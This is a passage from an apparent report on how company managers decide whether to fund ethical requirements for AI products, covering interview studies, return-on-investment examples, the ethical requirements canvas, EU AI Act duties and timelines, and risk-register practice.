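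In both studies, privacy was prominent, managers drew on general business ethics, and customers seldom asked for more. The managers who mentioned an effect on the business tended to speak of possibilities, such as the marketing value of a future certificate. But Baker-Brunnbauer's interviewees, whom he asked about the ethical aspects of their own AI systems, also discussed bias and knew that their datasets were or might be biased. Their answers make it more likely that the Finnish managers had heard of the problem but did not think of it when they considered how to run the business.

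His study has some of the same weaknesses. Nine people cannot represent managers in several countries, and interviewees can rate ethics highly without having to act on it. Some of them did report a practical pressure that does not appear in the Finnish study. They said younger employees would refuse to work on unethical projects, so ethics affected whom the company could hire and keep.

### What managers have said since 2023

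Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) suggest in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* that ethical requirements can have financial value. Between July and September 2023, they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies who had some insight into how their company set priorities. All 16 named fear of bad press as a reason to take responsible AI seriously, and 13 mentioned customers. A participant from a small company that made hiring software said it would make no profit without the trust of underserved communities and of small firms that could not afford biased systems.

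Fairness was part of what that company sold. Its result may differ from the Finnish one because buyers of hiring software have more to fear from bias than buyers of, for example, tools for measuring software quality. The method also matters, because Wang and colleagues studied what had persuaded companies in the past, so they were bound to hear more about success, and only four of their participants were managers or executives. One participant at a manufacturer reported that colleagues readily supported work on privacy and fairness but found accountability, transparency and effects on workers "murkier".

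In a larger study of middle managers, *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, including some directors, and surveyed 303 people who worked in product management in several countries. They asked participants about generative AI in their products and in their own work.

The survey and interview results support the finding that understanding is fragmented. About 77% of respondents said that a lack of clarity on what "responsibility" looks like was a challenge for them or their team. One interviewee called responsible AI "a buzzword" and said that many people did not know what to test or why. The 77% figure should be read with some caution, because 27% of the same respondents ticked "none" when asked about challenges, so at least a dozen people must have given both answers.

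Privacy again came first among the eight actions listed, with 47% of respondents having considered it and taken steps to protect data. But 31% had worked on transparency, for example by documenting datasets or models, and 30% had tested for bias. These requirements had therefore reached some product teams, which the Finnish interviews gave little reason to expect. About one in five respondents had taken none of the eight actions.

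Smith and colleagues relied on self-reported data. Only about half of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers; the others included product marketers, designers and engineers. Google funded the research, and a large California technology company circulated the call for interviewees, on the understanding that it would not see the data. The people who responded to the call may care more about the subject than their colleagues do.

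Executives are harder to study. Deng and colleagues list executive leadership and product managers among the roles that researchers have neglected. The largest exception in their review is Bughin's 2024 survey of more than 1,000 top executives in the United States and Europe. Their companies still struggled to apply published guidelines because the guidelines did not correspond to particular stages of development. This complaint is more specific than the Finnish managers', as one would expect from people who had at least tried to use a guideline.

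### The gap between teams and management

Agbese and colleagues started from the view that companies had made significant progress with ethical requirements at the technical level while higher management lagged behind. Part of their evidence is a survey of research on software engineering for AI, which found many studies of technical work and few of management. But the survey shows only what researchers chose to study, and managers could have been discussing ethical requirements without anyone writing a paper about it.

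Other support for the claim is weak. The researchers cite a 2020 blog post for the statement that product teams rarely raise ethical requirements with executives, except where a law such as privacy law is involved. Their own ten interviews show how some managers think, but they interviewed no developers at the same companies. To show a gap in understanding, someone would have to ask both groups the same questions.

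Developers at the time did not clearly understand ethical requirements better than managers did. Deng and colleagues found that studies from 2019 to 2022 often described developers who did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some who believed their work raised no such issues. Privacy was their main concern, as it was for the Finnish managers. Awareness has grown since then. In one study in the review, Vaast interviewed 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023, and they reported that their field now treated AI ethics as more important. Knowledge has grown more slowly, and more than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise or training to do it well.

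Research at Agbese's university, the University of Jyväskylä, gives a similar picture of developers. *Dissertation* (2025), the university's summary of Marianna Jantunen's doctoral thesis, reports that she surveyed developers and researchers about various AI scenarios. Their concerns included privacy, self-determination, and bias against groups such as women, whereas the Finnish managers had raised only privacy. The scenarios would have prompted such concerns, however, and Jantunen found that the researchers in particular had a deep understanding. Both groups still needed practical ways to build ethics into their work. For this she proposed ethical user stories and a five-stage model that companies can use to assess their own processes.

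*Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (2024) reports interviews with 25 people, including developers, testers, designers and project managers, who worked on four AI projects at a large South American software company. The participants often touched on the principles of responsible AI, although nobody had asked about it by name. But the interviewers had asked how they dealt with bias and prevented discrimination, so fairness was likely to come up. If interviewers had asked the Finnish executives the same thing, the fairness row in the table of EU requirements might not have been empty.

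There is much stronger evidence that employees see a gap in priorities. More than 120 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies often put responsible AI behind other AI work. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), many practitioners described a lack of ethical leadership and guidance, particularly from executives. Most of this testimony comes from employees below executive level, who may not know what was said in a board meeting or which other projects needed the money. Even so, a team that believes its executives do not care about ethics has little reason to bring them an ethical requirement.

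The product managers whom Smith and colleagues interviewed saw themselves more as "guardrails" than as gatekeepers. They upheld standards that others had set, and thought that managers above them made the important ethical decisions. Earlier research had portrayed product managers as gatekeepers because engineers and designers thought that product managers decided whether an ethical concern would delay a release. Some interviewees, mostly in larger companies, assumed that a specialist team had already dealt with any ethical concerns; one said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

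An engineer can therefore pass a concern to a product manager, who passes it to an executive, with each person expecting the next to decide. The Finnish interviews suggest that the executive may not act either. Unless the law already required action, the managers looked to what their customers wanted, and they said customers were not asking for it.

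## How managers decide which ethical requirements to fund

The Finnish managers whom Agbese and colleagues interviewed saw no financial value in ethical requirements, so these requirements are at a disadvantage when portfolio managers allocate developers' time.

### What goes into a business case

A business case is a written argument for a project. It covers the project's costs, benefits and risks, the alternatives, and how the project fits the company's strategy. Managers often rank business cases by return on investment (ROI), which is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. A project that costs €10,000 and brings in €15,000 has an ROI of 50%.

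Ethical requirements may have to compete for funding with products that promise large returns. *AI Strategy* (2026) explains how to rank AI products by expected return and applies the method to three candidates at Compass, a property brokerage. Compass's choices included a product later credited with at least $100 million a year in gross commissions. The people who devised the method helped to make those choices and wrote with hindsight, so the case illustrates the method but does not test how well it predicts. But anyone at such a company who wanted engineers to check property listings for bias would have had to compete with proposals of that size.

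Suppose that the company with the bus-ticketing app has three proposals and enough developers for two. The figures are invented.

| Proposal | Cost | Expected gain | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let passengers delete their travel history, as data protection law requires | €15,000 | €40,000 (a 10% lower chance of a €400,000 fine) | 167% |
| Accept another payment method | €36,000 | €54,000 in extra sales | 50% |
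| Make discount passes look like full-price passes | €12,000 | None entered | −100% |

The last proposal protects the dignity of passengers on low incomes. They need the bus, so most will keep using the app whatever the pass looks like, and no law forbids the current design. The product manager may be sure that the change is worthwhile, but she has no figure for its benefit, so the spreadsheet counts it as zero.

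She could try to put a figure on the benefit. If 300 more passengers gave up paper passes and each saved the company €50 in ticket-office costs, the gain would be €15,000 and the ROI 25%, which would still rank the proposal last.

Ten of the 16 people whom Wang and colleagues interviewed said that responsible AI comes second to a product's usefulness and financial success. One explained that "you need revenue to pay for the people" who will fix the ethical problems. According to Deng and colleagues, employees often meet resistance from leaders when responsible AI would cost money or delay a launch. Even managers in charge of responsible AI often spend their hiring budget on product development.

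Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed the same priorities in meetings. During 2023 they spent about 22 hours watching staff at a technology organisation that already had templates and training for responsible AI. In the project meetings, people mentioned responsible AI only once, in passing, and treated it as a low risk compared with client deadlines. One team filled in the templates too late to influence the design, solely to show clients that it had complied. The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers could not see what people discussed outside the meetings.

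### A ranking exercise in marine transport

In a study published in 2024, Mamia Agbese and three other researchers asked 12 Finnish software executives to make choices of this kind for an AI project in autonomous marine transport. The project was meant to cut emissions and improve service for passengers and cargo. It was still at the concept stage, where the IEEE 7000 process begins.

The executives first chose 11 ECCOLA cards that mattered to their businesses. In eight workshops of one to three hours each, they and the researchers then wrote 253 ethical user stories about three planned uses of the system.

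The executives ranked the stories using a common method called MoSCoW, named after its four labels. A "must have" is something the project is incomplete without. A "should have" is valuable, but the project can go ahead without it. A "could have" is worth doing if resources are left over. A "won't have" is irrelevant or unfeasible, or can wait for a later project.

MoSCoW is quick, and it lets managers rank a story without estimating its monetary value. The discount pass could be a "should have" even though nobody knows what it would earn. But MoSCoW does not limit the number of "must haves", so a manager whose "must haves" cost more than the budget still has to choose among them.

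Nine of the 12 executives took part in the ranking, and the other three were unavailable. The nine ranked 177 stories and left 76 (30%) unranked. Those 76 stories are unlikely to be funded, even though nobody rejected them.

The exercise produced seven requirements: traceability, communication, data quality, access to data, privacy, system security and accessibility. Four of the original 11 cards were dropped: explainability, system safety, environmental impact and auditability. The executives had never chosen the card on human oversight.

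### What the executives left out

These are odd omissions for a project about autonomous vessels that are supposed to reduce emissions. A ship that steers itself can hit something, and a person may need to take control to prevent a collision. The paper discusses only the seven requirements that remained, so we can only guess why the other four dropped out. The executives may have assumed that maritime law and the shipbuilders' own engineers would handle safety. Explainability may have survived under another name, since one of the published stories asks for "clear and explainable logic".

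The system safety and environmental impact cards both dropped out. This fits poorly with the earlier proposal by Agbese and colleagues that risk and sustainability were the best ways to bring ethics to executives, since these two cards are the closest to those ideas.

The study is stronger evidence against the sustainability argument. Security, privacy and data quality all made the final list, and each concerns a risk that software companies already manage, such as a data breach or expensive rework. Environmental impact dropped out even though lower emissions were one of the project's aims. But nine people on one project are too few to settle the matter, and ranking user stories is different from deciding which argument would persuade a board.

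The list also reflects who took part. The four stories the researchers published as examples are written from the point of view of a chief executive, a data protection manager, a system administrator and a "project stakeholder". These people want to prevent leaks, check that data are valid, keep the service running and avoid overruns. None of the four is a passenger or crew member. The other 249 stories may be more varied, but most of the participants were executives.

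The researchers class accessibility under fairness, but their discussion of fairness is mostly about biased algorithms and diverse development teams. The executives chose a card about whether people can use the system, which is weak evidence that they would pay to test for bias. They also ranked the stories without having to spend money on them, and might drop some of their "must haves" once they saw the cost.

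### The ethical requirements canvas

To help managers argue for such requirements, the researchers designed the ethical requirements canvas. It is based on business planning canvases, which summarise a company or product on a single sheet divided into boxes. The table describes the ethical requirements canvas's nine boxes and fills them in for the discount pass.

| Box | What managers enter | The discount pass |
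|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ethical requirements, for reference | Bystanders cannot tell who has a discount |
| 2 | The people affected, considering for example their age and vulnerability, and any non-human agents | Passengers on low incomes, ticket inspectors, the city that subsidises the discount |
| 3 | The business activities needed | Redesign the pass and brief the inspectors |
| 4 | The resources needed | Four weeks of a developer's time |
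| 5 and 6 | The effects on society and inside and outside the company | Less embarrassment for passengers, a new routine for inspectors |
| 7 | The cost of meeting the requirement and of ignoring it | €12,000 to meet it; complaints and a possible news story if the company ignores it |
| 8 | The benefits, and how the company might earn money from them | Fewer paper passes to print and sell |
| 9 | The advantages that could make the product succeed | A selling point when the city next chooses a ticketing company |

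The canvas improves on the spreadsheet in two ways. Box 7 covers the cost of doing nothing, which an ordinary business case can easily omit. The product manager also lists everyone affected, and may find someone with a reason to pay. The passengers will not pay more for a discreet pass, but the city might prefer a company that offers one.

The canvas has no box for how likely each effect is, so a product manager could fill boxes 8 and 9 with effects they only hope for. It also has no rule for comparing the discreet pass with the new payment method. The researchers suggest that a reputation for trustworthy AI could increase market share and profit, but they did not measure either. They had not yet tested the canvas with management teams and planned to do so through workshops and surveys. They also warn that its fixed structure could oversimplify ethical dilemmas and encourage managers to settle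 for the legal minimum.

### The arguments managers hear

The canvas has a space for managers to record a benefit, but someone still has to identify one. The people Wang and colleagues interviewed had tried several arguments to persuade their own companies.

The most common argument appealed to fear of bad press, and six participants found it useful to have a list of other companies' public failures ready. But the same fear can discourage companies from acting. One participant's company worked on responsible AI but would not talk about it or make any visible change, in case journalists found fault with the attempt. An argument from bad press may therefore win funding for an internal test more easily than for a feature that lets customers contest a decision.

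Customer demand fits most naturally into a business case because there is already a buyer. Deng and colleagues describe two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which work on explainability gained support inside companies once it was clear that customers wanted it. A sales manager can make the case much more easily by naming three clients who are asking for explanations than by predicting that clients will care some day.

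Other participants argued that ethical problems cost more to fix later, an idea that some call "ethical debt" by analogy with the technical debt of hurried programming. Four described building on companies' existing environmental work, such as carbon reporting and impact assessments. One of them found that executives' environmental commitments currently gave responsible AI "the most traction". This supports the sustainability argument better than the marine transport study does, although the argument probably works best at companies whose executives have already made such commitments.

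Companies can also try to stand out from their competitors through responsible AI. Seven participants mentioned publicity about firms that had mistreated or got rid of their responsible AI teams, which gave others a chance to look better. One said this was easier than competing with richer companies on generative AI. But another said that because nobody agrees on how much responsibility is enough, a company can claim to be responsible without doing much.

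*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) explains why the business case for ethical requirements is weaker when buyers cannot judge a product's quality. It applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones and so refuse to pay extra for any of them. Similarly, if buyers of CV-screening tools cannot tell a carefully tested tool from an untested one with reassuring marketing, the company that paid for the tests cannot charge more.

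Investors have the same difficulty. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Of these, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more information does not necessarily help, because a company that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to competitors and to lawyers who might sue it, a risk that a competitor avoids by publishing little.

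They propose independent certification based on how systems perform in real use. A certificate could give the CV company something to show buyers, but it would be worth getting only if buyers trusted the certifier and it brought in more money than it cost. Until such certification is available, a product manager who argues that responsible AI will distinguish the company should be able to say how a customer would notice the difference.

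### Calculating a return

Seven participants in Wang and colleagues' study wanted better measurements, because decision-makers respond to numbers as well as stories. In *The Return on Investment in AI Ethics*, Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues (2023) tried to provide a formula. They count three kinds of return: money earned or saved, a better reputation, and new capabilities, meaning skills and tools the company can reuse. They add up the expected returns, discounting later ones to their present value, and calculate the ROI in the usual way.

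Their example is a company with $100 million in revenue that spends $1 million on a platform for managing AI risks.

| What the company counts | Total investment | Present value of returns | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $6 million fine avoided the following year | $1 million | $5.4 million | 440% |
| The same, plus good press worth $0.5 million | $1 million | $5.85 million | 485% |
| The same, plus $0.5 million saved in software testing, for an extra $0.3 million | $1.3 million | $6.3 million | 385% |

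The example assumes that the company would certainly have been fined at the maximum rate in the draft EU AI Act, and that the platform would certainly have prevented the fine. If the platform had only a 5% chance of preventing such a fine, the first row's expected return would be $270,000, and the company would lose 73 cents of every dollar it invested. On that row alone, the chance would have to be at least 18.5% for the platform to break even.

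In the last row, the extra $0.3 million brings in $0.45 million at present value, so the company ends up $150,000 better off even though the ROI falls from 485% to 385%. A portfolio manager who ranked proposals by ROI alone would turn down this profitable addition.

Bevilacqua and colleagues call this a toy example and acknowledge that they have no data to support the framework. They expect work on bias to bring mostly reputational returns, and work on protecting users' data to bring revenue. If they are right, fairness work will be at a disadvantage in any company that trusts only the figures it can trace.

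Several of the same researchers later helped to produce the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The AI ethics trust engine*, which reports a 2025 survey of 915 executives in 19 countries. The institute divided their organisations into four groups by the share of AI spending that went to AI ethics, from 5% or less in the lowest group to 10% or more in the highest. Over two years, the highest group reported an average of 30% more operating profit from AI than the lowest.

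That figure is smaller than it sounds. The institute measured the percentage change in operating profit that executives attributed to AI, so "30% higher" could mean a rise of 7.8% instead of 6%. The executives also supplied the numbers, and it is hard to know how much of a company's profit came from AI.

The survey does not show that ethics spending caused the difference. The IBM Institute for Business Value accepts that such spending explains only a modest part of the benefit from AI, and thinks the link probably reflects how experienced a company is with AI. A company that has used AI for years may both earn more from it and have a larger ethics budget. Profitable companies can also afford to spend more. IBM has an interest in the result, because its AI Ethics Board sponsored the research and the company sells AI services.

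Although 59% of the executives said their AI ethics efforts were showing results, 62% reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values, and 60% named a lack of money as a key obstacle. If the returns were as clear as the headline figure suggests, fewer executives would probably have trouble finding the money.

A case study in the same publication shows more clearly what a company gets for its money. A team at a global financial services firm reviewed all 165 pieces of data that a credit-scoring model used in setting loan prices. It asked whether each could plausibly affect a person's ability to repay, and removed the three that could not. The senior manager in charge said such work was justified because it lowered the risk to the firm's reputation, but he gave no figure for the return.

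### What happens when ethics stops paying

A company that adopts an ethical requirement because it is profitable has a reason to drop it when it stops being profitable. If the bus company redesigns its discount pass to please the city, and the city then awards the contract to someone else, the company no longer has a business reason for the redesign, even though the old pass would embarrass passengers as much as before.

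Deng and colleagues found this worry in several studies. Some described organisations that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without addressing the underlying harms. A 2024 study described companies that followed ethical practices only where these suited their business. Many practitioners also thought that appeals to profit were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change.

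Budgets for responsible AI also seem to follow the economy. Five of the participants Wang and colleagues interviewed said they had received more resources in good times, and three said hiring freezes and heavier workloads had made the work harder to sustain. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta has disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft has closed its Ethics & Society division. A company that closes such a team may continue the work by moving the staff elsewhere, but outsiders have little means of checking.

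*Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* (2026) argues that researchers need to pursue ethics and business value together, because companies will not widely adopt responsible designs that ignore their finances. Wang and colleagues concede that their strategies may be "more of a patch than a treatment", but they think the strategies are worth using while larger reforms take shape, provided that they do not hinder those reforms.

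*Making Sense of AI Ethics and Governance Investments* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Berente and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 34 managers. Some justified their spending by their company's values, and others by money saved or earned. The financial justification was more effective at getting things done, but it encouraged short-term thinking and could look insincere, which would harm the reputation it was supposed to protect. The justification from values took a longer view but often gave little practical guidance. The paper recommends using both as a compromise, but this is a theoretical suggestion, and the paper does not show that companies which do so keep their commitments for longer.

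Neither reply fully answers the objection, because both explain how a requirement gets its first budget, while the objection is about what happens to it later. That depends partly on what the requirement costs to maintain. Once the bus company has redesigned its pass, changing it back would save almost nothing, so the new design could easily remain even after the argument for funding it stops persuading managers. The CV company has to pay somebody to test its tool for bias every quarter, and a manager looking for savings can cancel the next test without changing the product.

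## How ethical requirements enter through law and risk management

Managers find it harder to cancel a bias test that the law requires, or that the board expects to see in its quarterly risk review, than one that appears only in the company's own plans. They are also familiar with legal duties and business risks, and fund work on both without asking what it will earn. The Finnish executives whom Agbese and colleagues interviewed already handled privacy as a legal duty, and the researchers thought other ethical requirements could enter management as risks.

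### How privacy became a budgeted duty

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, turned the broad principle of privacy into tasks with time limits. If a customer asks a company to delete her data, the company normally has one month to respond. If someone steals the data, the company normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities. Before the company starts to use data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, it has to assess the effects in writing. A product manager can turn each of these duties into a work item with a cost.

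Companies that monitor people on a large scale as part of their main business, or handle a lot of sensitive data such as health records, must also appoint a data protection officer. The officer reports to the highest level of management. The company must give the officer enough resources and may not dismiss or penalise them for doing the job. The officer only advises and monitors, so a product manager still has to get the deletion feature built, and the company is responsible if nobody does.

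For the most serious breaches, the authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €80 million. This is why the bus-ticketing company could put a figure on the benefit of letting passengers delete their travel history.

The GDPR is so familiar that some executives equate AI ethics with data protection, although the two can conflict. The CV-screening company needs data on disability and ethnicity to find out whether its tool disadvantages disabled applicants or ethnic minorities, but the GDPR gives such data special protection. A cautious lawyer might advise against collecting any. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act in July, allows companies to use such data to find and correct bias, under strict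 conditions. For example, they may do so only if anonymised or artificial data would not work, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Companies whose systems are not high-risk are allowed to look for bias in this way but not required to.

### What the AI Act asks of management

The AI Act of 2024 follows a similar pattern for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software for sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan as examples. Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The CV company would be a provider of a high-risk system.

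Article 9 deals with risk management. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider has to do the following throughout the system's life:

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. Estimate how serious they are, both in normal use and under foreseeable misuse.
3. Look for further risks in the data it collects once the system is on the market.
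4. Take measures against the risks. It must remove or reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give customers information and, where appropriate, training.

The risk that remains must be acceptable, but the article does not specify who decides this or by what standard.

Providers must also test their systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance. The CV company therefore could not wait for the results and then pick a fairness measure that its tool passed. But Article 9 sets no specific thresholds, so the product manager would still have to justify choosing 0.8.

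Article 17 of the AI Act requires a quality management system, with written policies, procedures and instructions for complying with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists 13 things the system must cover, including design, testing, data management, the risk management system from Article 9, the reporting of serious incidents, and resources. The last is an accountability framework that sets out "the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for all the others.

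The framework requires the company to write down who is responsible for what, which makes it harder for executives to leave ethical requirements to developers without admitting it. But Article 17 does not require any of those people to be senior. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published non-binding guides to both articles. In the guide to Article 17, it suggests an owner for each of the other 12 items, and most are specialists or team members. A lawyer looks after the compliance strategy, a member of the quality assurance team monitors the system after its release, and someone from human resources manages resources. That person can recruit a tester but usually cannot approve the spending.

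A provider that breaches these duties will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now also for slightly larger ones that the European Union calls small mid-caps, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Small companies may also run a simpler quality management system. Banks can meet most of Article 17 by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them, but they must still meet its requirements on risk management, monitoring and serious incidents.

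### Which duties apply in December 2026

Neither article applies yet, although both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for systems such as the CV tool. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the changes to the AI Act on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The changes entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

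The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates that now apply.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that make general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; enforcement of most rules already in effect |
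| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; deadline for older generative systems to mark their output as artificial |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, including Articles 9 and 17, for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

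The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to begin once technical standards were ready, and no later than the dates in the last two rows. Parliament and the Council instead made those dates the fixed start, which makes it easier for a portfolio manager to plan.

The European Union gave two main reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Without standards, each company has to work out the details for itself. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, has since come out, but the rest were still in development in October 2026. BSI's *EN 18286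 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) describes the quality management standard as a structured way for providers to meet Article 17.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the AI Act requires too much of high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, presents it as a strength that the main provisions remain. On either account, managers have more time to prepare for nearly the same duties.

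One of the smaller changes could still affect what managers do. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support staff in learning about it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This is one of the few duties already in effect that apply to almost any company using AI, and it has become easier to meet with a single online course.

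The other change clarifies an exemption for older systems. If the CV company launches its tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without complying with Articles 9 and 17. It has to comply only once it significantly changes the design or, if the tool is meant for public authorities, by August 2030. A manager could therefore have a reason to postpone a redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer.

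### One concern in a risk register

Companies can manage ethical risks before the law requires it. Many already keep a risk register, which lists risks such as a data breach or the loss of a major customer, along with an owner, a rating and a planned response for each. They can add ethical concerns to the same register.

AESIA gives the example of an AI system that helps an employer decide whom to promote. The company first lists the parts of the system and considers what could go wrong with each. If the training data contains too many or too few people from a particular group, the system could discriminate against some employees.

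The company next rates each risk from 1 to 3 for probability and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiplies the two for a score of up to 15. It also sets its risk appetite, the highest score it will accept. AESIA sets this at 4 because the system could affect employees' fundamental rights. It rates discrimination 3 for both probability and impact. The resulting score of 9 is above the limit of 4, so the company has to respond.

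An organisation has four options for handling a risk from an AI system: reduce it, accept it, avoid it by giving up the system, or transfer it, for example by buying insurance. AESIA points out that transferring a risk is a way to protect the organisation. If an employee were denied a promotion because of the system, insurance might pay the employer's legal costs, but the employee would still not have been promoted.

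If the company chooses to reduce the risk, it has to make discrimination unlikely or its consequences less serious. Lowering the probability from 3 to 2 is not enough, because the score would still be 6. The finished entry might look like this, with a hypothetical response, owner and review.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The system discriminates against some employees in promotions |
| Cause | A group is over- or under-represented in the training data |
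| First rating | 3 × 3 = 9, against an accepted level of 4 |
| Response | Add data on under-represented groups; compare recommendation rates before each round of promotions |
| Owner | Chief risk officer |
| Rating after the response | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Review | Every six months, and whenever developers retrain the system |

The choice of owner affects whether the response happens. In its guide to Article 17, AESIA suggests the chief data officer or the system's owner in one place and the chief risk officer in another. In a small company, the owner could be whoever manages the AI system. A chief risk officer can stop a release more easily, while the system's manager knows more about the data but may have promised customers a launch date. AESIA recommends that senior managers publish a risk policy, provide resources, give people the authority to act, and connect AI risks with the company's other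 risks.

The review has to check the test's results as well as confirm that the test took place. If the next comparison shows a large difference between groups, the owner should raise the probability again and choose a stronger response. Otherwise the register will still show a 3, which was based on an earlier expectation that the response would work.

The scores look more exact than they are. AESIA describes rating as a qualitative and subjective exercise. In its example, a leak of employees' personal data has an impact of 4 and discrimination has an impact of 3, but another company could reasonably reverse the two. Multiplying likelihood by impact can also rank a critical harm below a minor one. An unlikely but critical harm scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a very likely harm of low impact scores 3 × 2 = 6. An executive who reads only the top of the list might never reach the critical harm.

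### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework ask of executives

A register is of little use unless senior managers read it. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, addresses this by describing a management system for AI, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. Top management must adopt an AI policy that fits the company's strategy, build the standard's requirements into ordinary business processes, provide resources, assign responsibility and authority, and review the whole system at planned intervals. The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups, society and the company itself.

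An outside auditor can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, and a sales manager can show the certificate to customers. But *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026), a study of a certified start-up, explains that the certificate covers an organisation, whereas the AI Act sets requirements for each AI system, such as what it must log. The EU has not recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for complying with the Act. The CV company could therefore have a certificate and still sell a tool that does not meet the Act's requirements.

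The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its use is voluntary, and NIST does not certify companies that use it. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Map" covers the setting a system will operate in and the risks that could arise there, "Measure" covers analysing and tracking those risks, and "Manage" covers deciding what to do about them. "Govern" supports the other three and is the most directly addressed to executives.

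Under "Govern", executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risks. The company decides how much risk it will tolerate, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, and documents who does what. It trains its staff and plans how to retire systems safely. It also collects feedback from people outside the team that built a system, including feedback on how the system could affect individuals and society. If the company asks people such as rejected job applicants, it could learn of concerns that nobody on the team would think of.

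NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. Its framework sets no numerical limit that would rule out an executive at the CV company accepting a ratio of 0.6 between women's and men's shortlisting rates. A product manager who disagreed could still use the framework to ask the executive to put the decision in writing and take responsibility for it.

### The American accord

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced more specific commitments by some of the largest AI companies. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

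The dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), the accord is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

These commitments resemble a legal duty because they set a deadline and specify who must do the work. An outside auditor could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or chosen not to report. But a company that missed the deadline would be breaking a promise rather than a law, and the audits' usefulness will depend on the standards due in January and on who sees the results. The deadline applies to only six companies. The maker of a CV tool or a ticketing app has made no such promise, but may be affected if it builds its product on one of those companies' models.

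### Whose harm the register records

A company that adds ethics to its existing risk register may end up recording mainly harm to itself. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which for a company usually include profit, growth and a good reputation. The AI Act instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In the study by Agbese and colleagues, one of the Finnish managers wanted to add ethics to frameworks that dealt with risks to the business.

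The difference can change what the company does. In the following table, the ratings for harm to employees come from AESIA's example, and those for harm to the company are invented.

| | Harm to employees | Harm to the company |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen | The system discriminates in promotions | An employee finds out and sues |
| Probability (1–3) | 3 | 1 |
| Impact (1–5) | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 9 | 4 |
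| Decision if the company accepts up to 4 | Respond | Accept the risk |

The probability of a lawsuit is low because employees rarely learn why they were passed over. Keeping the system's workings secret lowers the company's risk score further without making discrimination any less likely. A company can avoid underestimating such risks by giving each one two ratings, one for harm to the people affected and one for harm to itself, and acting on the higher rating.

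The company still sets its own risk appetite. The executives who decide that a score of 4 is acceptable are setting a limit for employees who will miss a promotion as a result. Consulting employees or their representatives first would help, especially as they may know of risks missing from the register.

### What the law leaves out

Article 9 is better in this respect because it starts with harm to people. But it covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and only those that the provider can reasonably reduce by designing the system differently or by providing technical information. It does not mention how much electricity a system uses, although environmental well-being is one of the seven requirements in the EU guidelines. Since the ticketing app is not high-risk, the company has no duty under Article 9 to consider whether its discount pass embarrasses anyone.

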